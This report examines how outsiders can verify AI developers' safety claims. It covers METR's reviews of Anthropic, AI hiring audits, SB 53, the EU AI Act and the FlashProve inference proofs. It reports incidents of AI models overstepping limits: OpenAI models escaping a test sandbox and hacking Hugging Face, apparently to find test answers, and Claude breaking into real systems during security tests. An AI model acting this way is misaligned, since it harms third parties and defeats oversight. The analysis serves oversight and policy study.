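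Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. At first, three had said the model was likely to meet it within three months, and two had said it already could. Anthropic contacted those five and wrote that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

In March, METR criticized this procedure but repeated its result, writing that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. When METR obtained more details for its next review, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, explaining that this person "was clearly answering something different". According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), fifteen people had actually put the chance below 50 percent and one had not directly answered. METR had therefore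 passed on a false count for two months, although it had seen the unredacted sabotage report and asked more than two dozen questions about it.

METR rated the miscount a significant issue, but the survey had worse problems. The lowest answer that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Even if all 16 had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model met the threshold, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it did. Employees could also tell from the survey's title that it concerned a safety threshold, and in the key table they answered questions about abilities "we don't expect to see".

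The follow-up could also only make the result less worrying. Anthropic asked the five people who had given worrying answers whether they had misunderstood, but it apparently did not ask the eleven others, some of whom might have misunderstood too. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations, so here too it was partly trusting Anthropic.

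METR published its review on 8 May and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the company's evidence. It still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, because of its own test results and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any relevant science. METR gave the survey little weight, so the miscount was not decisive. A model that a company uses only internally, like Anthropic's Model 2, would have no record of public use to rely on.

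In April, METR had sent Anthropic two versions of the review. One assessed the report as it stood, and the other assumed the company would correct it. METR published both and recommended the first to readers. Otherwise, the correction might have removed the public evidence of the error.

### The October review and Anthropic's veto

METR's next review covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and involved no new testing. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument made sense and whether the public version gave a fair impression of the internal one, but they could not compare the internal version with the underlying data.

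Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from very low to low. Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed with the new rating, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of the August report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, METR had found that the redactions hardly mattered, and readers who assumed the same in August would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

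Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it, but it did neither. After hearing from the company, METR made minor wording changes and one improvement to its method, and said that it had not changed any conclusions. Anthropic had also held a veto over the March and May reviews, but had allowed METR to say publicly that they were under way, so people would have noticed if one had failed to appear. An unused veto can still affect a review if reviewers soften a sentence to avoid a dispute. METR says that this did not affect its conclusions, but the public cannot check that.

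By its November review of the section on automated research, METR had wider access and firmer rights to disclose redactions.

### Who could have found the missing weapons filters?

The most serious known error in Anthropic's February report was in a part that METR did not review. The company itself disclosed the error, which was that the weapons filters had been missing from the contractors' platforms for eleven months. The Next Web reported 133 million exchanges over that period, or about 400,000 a day.

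METR's May review covered only automated research. It left out the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, a field in which METR says it lacks expertise. But reviewing them might not have helped either, because if Anthropic had overlooked the contractors' platforms when it wrote the assessment, the unredacted version would presumably have left them out too.

Testing the model would probably have been falsely reassuring. An evaluator who asked Claude dangerous questions through the ordinary public service would have found working filters and concluded that Anthropic's description was accurate. To find the gap, the evaluator would have had to know that contractors' accounts worked differently and test the model on one.

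A checklist could have failed in the same way. If asked whether the filters were running, Anthropic might have said yes in good faith, just as it had once said that the training pressure was negligible. A request for a list of every route by which people can get answers from the model, and which filters run on each, would have had a better chance of working, because someone would have had to ask the team in charge of the contractors. Interviews might also have worked, but only if the evaluators had picked someone from that team, which is unlikely with a single volunteer.

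The most reliable check would have been to compare Anthropic's computing logs, which should record how many exchanges its models handled, with the filters' logs, which should record how many were screened. A difference of 400,000 a day ought to be visible unless it is tiny compared with total traffic, and counting each platform separately would solve that problem. An evaluator would need both sets of logs, and the computing logs would have to come from the machines themselves, because a list drawn up by the safety team could omit the same platforms again.

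A similar exercise did uncover a missing input that summer. In the three security incidents that Rep. Casar's office had asked about, Claude broke into other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling records to share with METR found a fourth incident in a set of runs that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

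The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed the model's sabotage risk in March, nobody at either organization seems to have known about the break-in. METR was partly reassured by the lack of major incidents in public use. That observation was still correct, because the break-in happened during a test, but METR had judged the model on an incomplete record of its behaviour.

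## Laws that rely on company statements: New York City, California and the European Union

METR could review Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies chose to cooperate. A law can require companies to make statements and punish false ones, but the companies usually still supply the facts. New York City has applied such a law to automated hiring tools since July 2023, long enough to judge how it works.

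### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants or rates employees for promotion. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, an employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

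The auditor's main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the tool selects 30 percent of female applicants and 40 percent of male applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

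Even when the auditor's arithmetic is correct, the ratio depends on who is in the data. Suppose 200 of the 700 rejected women left the question about sex blank, so the auditor could not count them. The women's selection rate becomes 300 out of 800, or 37.5 percent, and the ratio rises to 0.94. Leaving out 63 rejected women would be enough to lift it above 0.8.

Deleting rejected applications can make the tool look fairer even if the employer deletes the same share of men's and women's. Suppose the employer deletes half of each after a few months to save storage. The auditor then sees 300 women selected out of 650 and 400 men out of 700, for rates of 46.2 and 57.1 percent and a ratio of 0.81. If the employer deleted every rejected application, both rates would be 100 percent and the tool would look perfectly fair. None of the three duties in the law requires an auditor to look for deleted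 applications.

Few employers have published an audit. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reported that researchers at Cornell University looked at 391 New York City employers in January 2024 and found audit results from only 18, or just under 5 percent. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer whose managers treat the score as one factor among several doesn't have to publish an audit, and outsiders can't see how much weight the managers give the score. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who writes about AI in hiring, told SHRM that the law was "absolutely toothless" because it left employers so much discretion.

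In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they knew of from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in total, and described extensive difficulties in finding them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their test calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology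 office.

Both reviews started from documents that employers had posted. The city could check these documents against the rules from a desk, but it missed most of the apparent problems. Neither review could have revealed deleted applications, and neither covered employers that had posted nothing.

The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These steps would help establish whether the law covers a tool. A demonstration does not show who applied last year, so the department would also need the applicant records. Separately, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

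### What California's developers must publish and may hide

California does not require an outside audit of its AI developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish:

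- a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its weights;
- an explanation within 30 days if it makes a material change to that framework;
- a report with each new or substantially modified model, which summarizes its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

The company must also follow its own framework. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

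Developers send some information only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The public cannot obtain these documents through a records request. For a model like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, the state would therefore receive only a summary that the company wrote.

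Under SB 53, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator can then compare the two versions, but the comparison is reliable only if the developer has not altered the private one. A developer could make alterations detectable by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the full text on the same day as the redacted version, but the law does not require this.

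SB 53 does not let the state inspect the unredacted documents on demand or test a model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to give the Attorney General access to their unredacted safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened a group of experts to plan a new approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

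### False statements and honest mistakes

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out the platforms without weapons filters. If this was an oversight, it probably satisfies the first half of this exception. But a court could still ask whether it was reasonable to rate the risk without first listing every route by which people could reach the models. Because the exception protects an honest developer only if it also took reasonable care, it gives developers some reason to check their own inputs.

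The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company that qualifies as large under SB 53, $1 million is no more than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project used OpenAI's published framework to accuse the company of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and that its framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were required only if the model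 could also work on its own for long periods.

The Midas Project could get this far with public documents because it was trying to check whether OpenAI had followed a rule. If OpenAI's reading of that rule is right, the dispute depends on how long the model can work on its own, and OpenAI has the best evidence about that.

### The attack that California did not hear about first

In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that linked them to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look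 for the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests.

KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Most of the incidents a developer must report involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which KQED took to cover OpenAI's test. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not escape. OpenAI's duty to report may depend on whether the models deceived the company along the way, which an outsider could learn only from its records.

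California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has some power to demand such records because he can issue subpoenas under his general authority. He announced a formal investigation in August, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

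The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments, and that it had recently admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If this is true, the investigation revealed far more incidents than the public knew about. But the state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and nuisance, both much older than SB 53.

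A subpoena can therefore start an input check but does not guarantee that the state can finish it. The Attorney General also needs a reason to start, which in this case was an attack that the victim had noticed and made public. A report from an employee could also be a reason. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Other employees, such as someone who runs a platform for contractors, must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

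Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while it "empowers government bodies to verify" their claims. The law's text shows its reliance on companies more clearly than its provisions for verification. In November 2026 the Carnegie group still listed basic choices California had to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It wrote that the state would need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

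Whether the law applies depends on how much computing power went into a model, which outsiders cannot see. The legislature anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions each year from January 2027, preferring ones that people outside the company can verify. Annual summaries of incident reports, with the companies' names removed, are also due from 2027.

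### What the European Union's AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with the EU's law and finds that governments are converging on the broad outline but disagree on definitions and scope.

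The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before the duties began comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk uses such as hiring, but not its enforcement powers over these models.

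A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can meet its duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

Under the Code, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, receives much more information than the public. Signatories send it their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. The model report contains the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, its test results, its safeguards and any available reports by outside evaluators. Signatories must also tell the office about serious incidents. They need to publish only summaries of the framework and model reports,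 without sensitive details, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The Code also provides a small check on inputs by requiring the model report to include, for each relevant test, at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model received and produced. In the invented case of the 100 dangerous tasks, the grading model had marked four harmful answers as refusals. A random sample of five answers would have only about a 19 percent chance of including at least one of those four. If the AI Office asked for 25 answers, which the Code allows, the chance would be about 69 percent. But the developer draws the sample, presumably from the 100 runs it counted, so the office would never see the 20 runs the developer discarded.

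Under the Act itself, the Commission can go further and demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require access to the model for these tests, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This applies even to a developer that gives an incorrect or incomplete answer to a formal request, or refuses access for a test.

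The EU's powers would work better than California's on a problem like Anthropic's missing filters, but only if the AI Office thought to ask for a list of every platform and its filter records. The Commission could then fine Anthropic if the list was incomplete, which would give the company's staff a strong reason to check every platform.

The Act's duties mostly concern models that a company puts on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. California's summaries do cover internal use.

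### How accountants test a client's records

Accountants have dealt with private inputs for much longer than AI regulators have, and they distinguish two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the level of a full annual audit, the auditor collects enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that the accounts present the company's finances fairly. For limited assurance, the accountant mainly asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit together, then reports only having found nothing to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. Even reasonable assurance can fail, because managers can work together to forge records.

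An auditor can't reach reasonable assurance just by checking the client's sums. The international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, requires auditors who use information from a client to obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete. Accuracy and completeness need different tests. To find invented sales, an auditor picks entries from the sales ledger and looks for the delivery notes. To find missing sales, the auditor picks delivery notes and looks for the ledger entries. Auditors often write directly to the client's bank, because a client can alter its copy of a bank statement.

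An auditor of a hiring tool could do the same. If the auditor takes names from the employer's dataset and finds each person's application, the data are probably accurate, but this check wouldn't show whether the employer had deleted half the rejections. To find deletions, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the records of the website where the employer advertised the job. If the website passed on 2,000 applications and the dataset contains 1,350, the auditor knows to ask about the other 650.

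An auditor who only divides one of the employer's numbers by another has not done enough work to provide either level of assurance. METR's October review of Anthropic, which did not cover the underlying data, was closer to limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues, who proposed similar levels for audits of AI developers, also recommended an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. New York's Comptroller played a similar role when it repeated the city's reviews.

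### Who can check the inputs

| Law | Who could check the inputs | Main obstacle | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The auditor whom the employer hires, or the city | The auditor need not look beyond the employer's data, and the city has mostly waited for complaints | $1,500 per violation per day |
| California, SB 53 | The Attorney General, through a subpoena or lawsuit | SB 53 has no inspection power of its own, and the state needs a reason to suspect something | $1 million per violation |
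| EU, AI Act | The AI Office or experts it appoints | It has to know what to ask for, and the developer chooses what goes into the model report | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU has by far the strongest legal powers of the three, but they had been in force for only four months by December 2026. New York City's experience suggests that an agency may not use the powers it has.

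The best argument for all these laws is that a written statement gives people something to hold a company to. Before SB 53, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked mainly embarrassment, but now it risks a lawsuit. It must also publish and justify material changes to the framework, so it can't quietly rewrite it. Even a statement that nobody verified when it was published can become useful years later, when an employee comes forward or an accident exposes the facts. California's case against OpenAI, for example, relies partly on the company's own earlier assurances.

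Critics reply that liability deters little if nobody checks what companies say. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The largest known case so far has fitted that description. Simple arithmetic also supports the critics. If a false statement has a 5 percent chance of being discovered, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $50,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue in the billions. At the same odds, the expected cost of a €300 million fine is €15 million. These figures understate the deterrent, because a lawsuit also takes up a company's time and harms its reputation. But an agency that checked even a few reports at random each year would probably add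 more deterrence than a higher fine that companies don't expect to pay.

Liability can also make company statements less useful. SB 53 holds a developer to a framework that it writes itself, so a vague framework is the safest legally. OpenAI defended itself by pointing to ambiguous wording, and a promise to take "appropriate" precautions would be even harder to break. Developers may also promise less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, KQED reports. Competition may explain this better than fear of lawsuits. Whatever the reason, later checks of whether a developer kept its promises would not cover the ones it had dropped, so it could still pass.

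## Proving which model gave an answer: FlashProve

A safety test is useful to the public only if the developer then serves the model it supplied for testing. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, and advertised a second-place score on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had earned that score with a different version, tuned for conversation, which it did not release. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta's announcement did mention an "experimental chat version", but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters.

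Outsiders could run the released model themselves and see that it answered differently, but they can't do this with a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, lists cheaper substitutes that a company could use without its customers noticing, such as a smaller model at busy times, a more heavily compressed copy of the advertised one, or a stored answer to a similar earlier question. Someone other than the company may also be at fault. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) considers services that pass requests to other companies' models and could switch models to save money, as well as attackers who tamper with answers on their way to the user.

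Anthropic published that work on 2 November 2026 together with FlashProve, free software it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. FlashProve can prove that a model fixed in advance gives a particular answer. Anthropic had earlier publicly promised to build such a prototype, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a description of a research meeting by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

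### How a zero-knowledge proof works

FlashProve relies on the same kind of proof that Kroll and colleagues proposed for the visa lottery, but the sealed data are a model's weights. It works in four steps:

1. The developer computes a commitment C from its weights w and a random number r, and publishes C.
2. A client sends a prompt x and receives an answer y.
3. The developer produces a proof of this statement: "I know a w and an r that give C, and the model with weights w outputs y on x."
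4. The client runs a checking program on C, x, y and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects.

The client never sees w. A good proof system has three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and the developer follows the procedure, the program accepts.
- Soundness: if the developer does not know such weights, the program rejects, except with a negligible probability, however the developer tries to cheat.
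- Zero knowledge: the client learns nothing about w except that the statement is true.

The developer has to prove that it knows the weights, because a proof that suitable weights exist would show very little. C is much shorter than w, so countless other sets of weights also match it, though no practical computer could find one.

Cryptographers call a proof system zero knowledge if a program without access to w, called the simulator, could produce proofs that nobody can tell from real ones. Real proofs then cannot contain information about w. This does not contradict soundness, because the simulator is allowed to do something that no real developer can, such as choosing the checker's random questions in advance.

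Random questions make checking quick. The client cannot repeat the model's calculation, so the developer encodes a record of it as polynomials, which are expressions like 3x² + 5x + 1 but with many more terms. Two different polynomials of degree d have the same value at no more than d points. If an error in the record turns the correct polynomial into a different one, a test at one random point will almost certainly reveal it. With a degree of one million and 2^64 possible points, the probability of missing the error is at most 10^6 / 2^64, or about 1 in 18 trillion.

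The developer must commit to its record before it learns the point, or it could prepare a false record that is correct at that point. Systems like FlashProve enforce this order with a hash function, which turns any file into a short, scrambled number. The developer seals its record, and the hash of the sealed record determines the point. The developer and the checker don't need to exchange messages live, so anyone can check the proof later.

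### From a neural network to equations

The proof covers equations between whole numbers, so the developer has to put the model into that form. Suppose one unit of a model has the weights 2, −3 and 1 and receives the inputs 5, 1 and 4. Its sum, 2 × 5 − 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 11, is already such an equation.

Suppose the model then divides this sum by 4 and rounds down. To express the rounding, the developer can supply a quotient q and a remainder s such that 11 = 4q + s, and show that s is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Only q = 2 and s = 3 satisfy both conditions. Without the limit on s, a dishonest developer could choose q = 1 and s = 7 and continue with the wrong value. For steps without a simple equation, such as turning scores into probabilities, FlashProve uses tables of inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that each pair it used is in the table.

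A real model needs an enormous number of these equations. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing proof system, counts about 600 billion values in the record of a 32-billion-parameter model processing 16,384 tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it reads and writes. To handle this size, a proof system can cut large operations into segments, prove each separately and merge the proofs into one. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes such a design for models as large as DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters).

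The equations also have to stop a developer from cheating with large numbers. Proof systems calculate modulo a prime p, so numbers start again from 0 when they reach p, like the hours on a clock. If p were 13, then 16 and 3 would count as equal, and a dishonest developer could replace one with the other. The designers therefore have to keep every intermediate result small enough that it doesn't wrap around. Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2^31, which leaves little room because a single sum in a large model can reach 2^30. FlashProve's prime is close to 2^64, which leaves more room.

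Ordinary AI servers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same model can therefore give slightly different results depending on how many other requests it is handling. FlashProve avoids this problem by proving the output of an integer version of the model. According to Solberg, that version's first choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another.

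Song objects that providers don't run this integer version, so an honest provider will sometimes be unable to prove an answer. Longer answers are more likely to fail. If each token had an independent 6.8 percent chance of differing between the two versions, they would agree on all of a 100-token answer less than once in 1,000 times. Song adds that each failed proof leaks a little information about the hidden calculation.

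A provider could remove the mismatch by serving the integer version to its customers, if that version's answers are good enough. FlashProve ran no standard tests of answer quality. In Sable, Solberg tested two models, and their integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in general knowledge and school mathematics. The loss in quality may therefore be small, but the provider would also have to rebuild its service around the integer version.

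### What FlashProve can prove

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the model whose leaderboard score had caused the dispute, using a copy that a third party had compressed to 4 bits per weight. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, but only about 17 billion are active for any one token. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the work of proving grows with the number of active parameters. The software also loads the weights in pieces from the computer's main memory, so it needs only one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

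That GPU, an Nvidia H100, can prove about 110 tokens per second. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the other main figures. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds with 24 threads or 21 seconds with one. Computing C takes 39 minutes, and the developer can then use it for about 16 million requests. A client has to download only 6.5 MB for C, whereas the compressed weights would take up about 200 GB.

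Across Anthropic's runs, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only previous proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens, at 110 tokens per second, but only when it handles 24 requests together. A single request of 1,024 tokens takes about a minute.

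The figure of 110 tokens per second includes all the text that the model reads. Solberg points out that, by default, each proof confirms only one new token, the one that the model ranks highest after the preceding text. A batch of 24 requests takes about 221 seconds, so one GPU confirms a new token roughly every 9 seconds. To confirm a 300-token answer, the provider would need 300 proofs, which would take 46 minutes and fill 5.6 GB. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard than being the model's top choice, so it will also accept more tokens that came from another model.

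Always choosing the most likely token is called greedy decoding. Commercial chatbots usually draw at random from several likely tokens, and FlashProve does not check the draw. A provider could therefore keep drawing until it got an answer it liked. It could also cut an answer short, and FlashProve would accept the shortened answer as valid. The limit of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words, rules out most long documents and nearly all work by AI agents.

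Sable avoids some of these limits but has others:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Covered by one proof | One new token by default | The whole answer, including where it stops |
| Random choice of tokens | Not checked | Checked |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
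| Proof size | 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB |
| Time to check | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |

The figures in the last row are not directly comparable, because Solberg measured Sable against its own integer version and Anthropic measured FlashProve against ordinary serving software. Solberg estimates that Sable would leak a model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits open models like Maverick, while closed models from Anthropic or OpenAI would need something like FlashProve.

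### Who checked the checker?

A client who accepts a proof relies on the program that checks it. According to Constantin, Claude helped build FlashProve, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore wrote proofs of completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

The team also wrote two checking programs, a fast one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean. The Lean proofs show that the slow program accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. They do not cover the fast program, although the two programs gave the same result on every test proof. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Somebody still has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express what people want to know,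 because a correct proof does not show that the right theorem was proved.

The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. This is more worrying for developers than for clients. Clients are protected if the checking program is sound, because it will reject a faulty proof. But a bug could put information about the developer's secret weights into a proof that passes.

### Checking a sample of answers

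Proving an answer costs more than 70 times as much as serving it, so few providers would prove every answer. Secure enclaves are a cheaper way to identify the model, but the client then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Providers could also prove a random sample of answers.

Suppose a provider secretly takes 5 percent of its answers from a cheaper model. An auditor picks 60 answers at random and demands a proof for each. If every substituted answer fails its check, the auditor has a 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent chance of catching at least one, whether the provider gave a thousand answers or a billion. If only 1 percent of the answers are substituted, 60 checks have a 45 percent chance of catching one, and the auditor needs 299 checks to reach 95 percent.

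The provider must fix its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check, because otherwise it could use the right model only for those. For a single client's answers, the client's saved copies are enough. To sample from all customers, the auditor needs a sealed list of answers from the provider, which could leave out answers that came from a different model. The auditor must also count a missing proof as a failure, because otherwise the provider could withhold a proof and blame a software fault.

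With FlashProve's default setting, the auditor would catch less than this calculation suggests, because each proof confirms one token and a cheaper model will often choose the same token as the real one. If the two models agree half the time, only 2.5 percent of checks will fail, and 60 checks have a 78 percent chance of exposing the provider. If they agree 90 percent of the time, as a lightly compressed copy might, the chance falls to 26 percent.

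Honest providers could also fail. If a provider serves the usual 16-bit version and the mismatch rates Solberg reports hold for its answers, an auditor should expect about four to six failures in 60 checks without any cheating, more than the three that a 5 percent substitution would cause. Either the auditor would then need to compare the number of failures with the expected number, which takes a much larger sample, or the provider would have to serve the integer version.

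Other researchers reduce the computation by sampling within a single answer. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) replace the full proof with a lightweight sampling protocol, because full proofs could take hundreds of seconds per query even for models with billions of parameters. Song's system lets the provider run its normal floating-point software, records the run, and proves a random selection of the steps to within the expected rounding error. This addresses Song's own objection to integer versions. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song's fully masked proof has so far covered models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, far smaller than Maverick.

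### What a valid proof leaves open

C fixes a set of weights, but a client cannot tell from C whether anyone tested them for safety. An outside evaluator could demand proofs during its tests and publish the C for the weights it tested. Customers who later received proofs for the same C would know that their answers came from the tested weights. METR had to trust OpenAI about which version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final, and a published commitment would have let it check whether the weights changed afterwards. But METR's tests are currently far too long for FlashProve, because a model working on a programming task for hours produces many times more than 1,024 tokens.

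Comparing two commitments is also difficult because FlashProve mixes a random number into C to hide the weights, so the same model can have many different commitments. A developer that used one C with the evaluator and another with the public would have to prove that they contain the same weights. A commitment runs out after about 16 million requests, and the developer would then have to prove that the new one contains the same weights as the old. A large chatbot service could reach that number in a day if it proved every request. Sable's simpler commitment has no such limit, and anyone with an open model's weights can recompute it.

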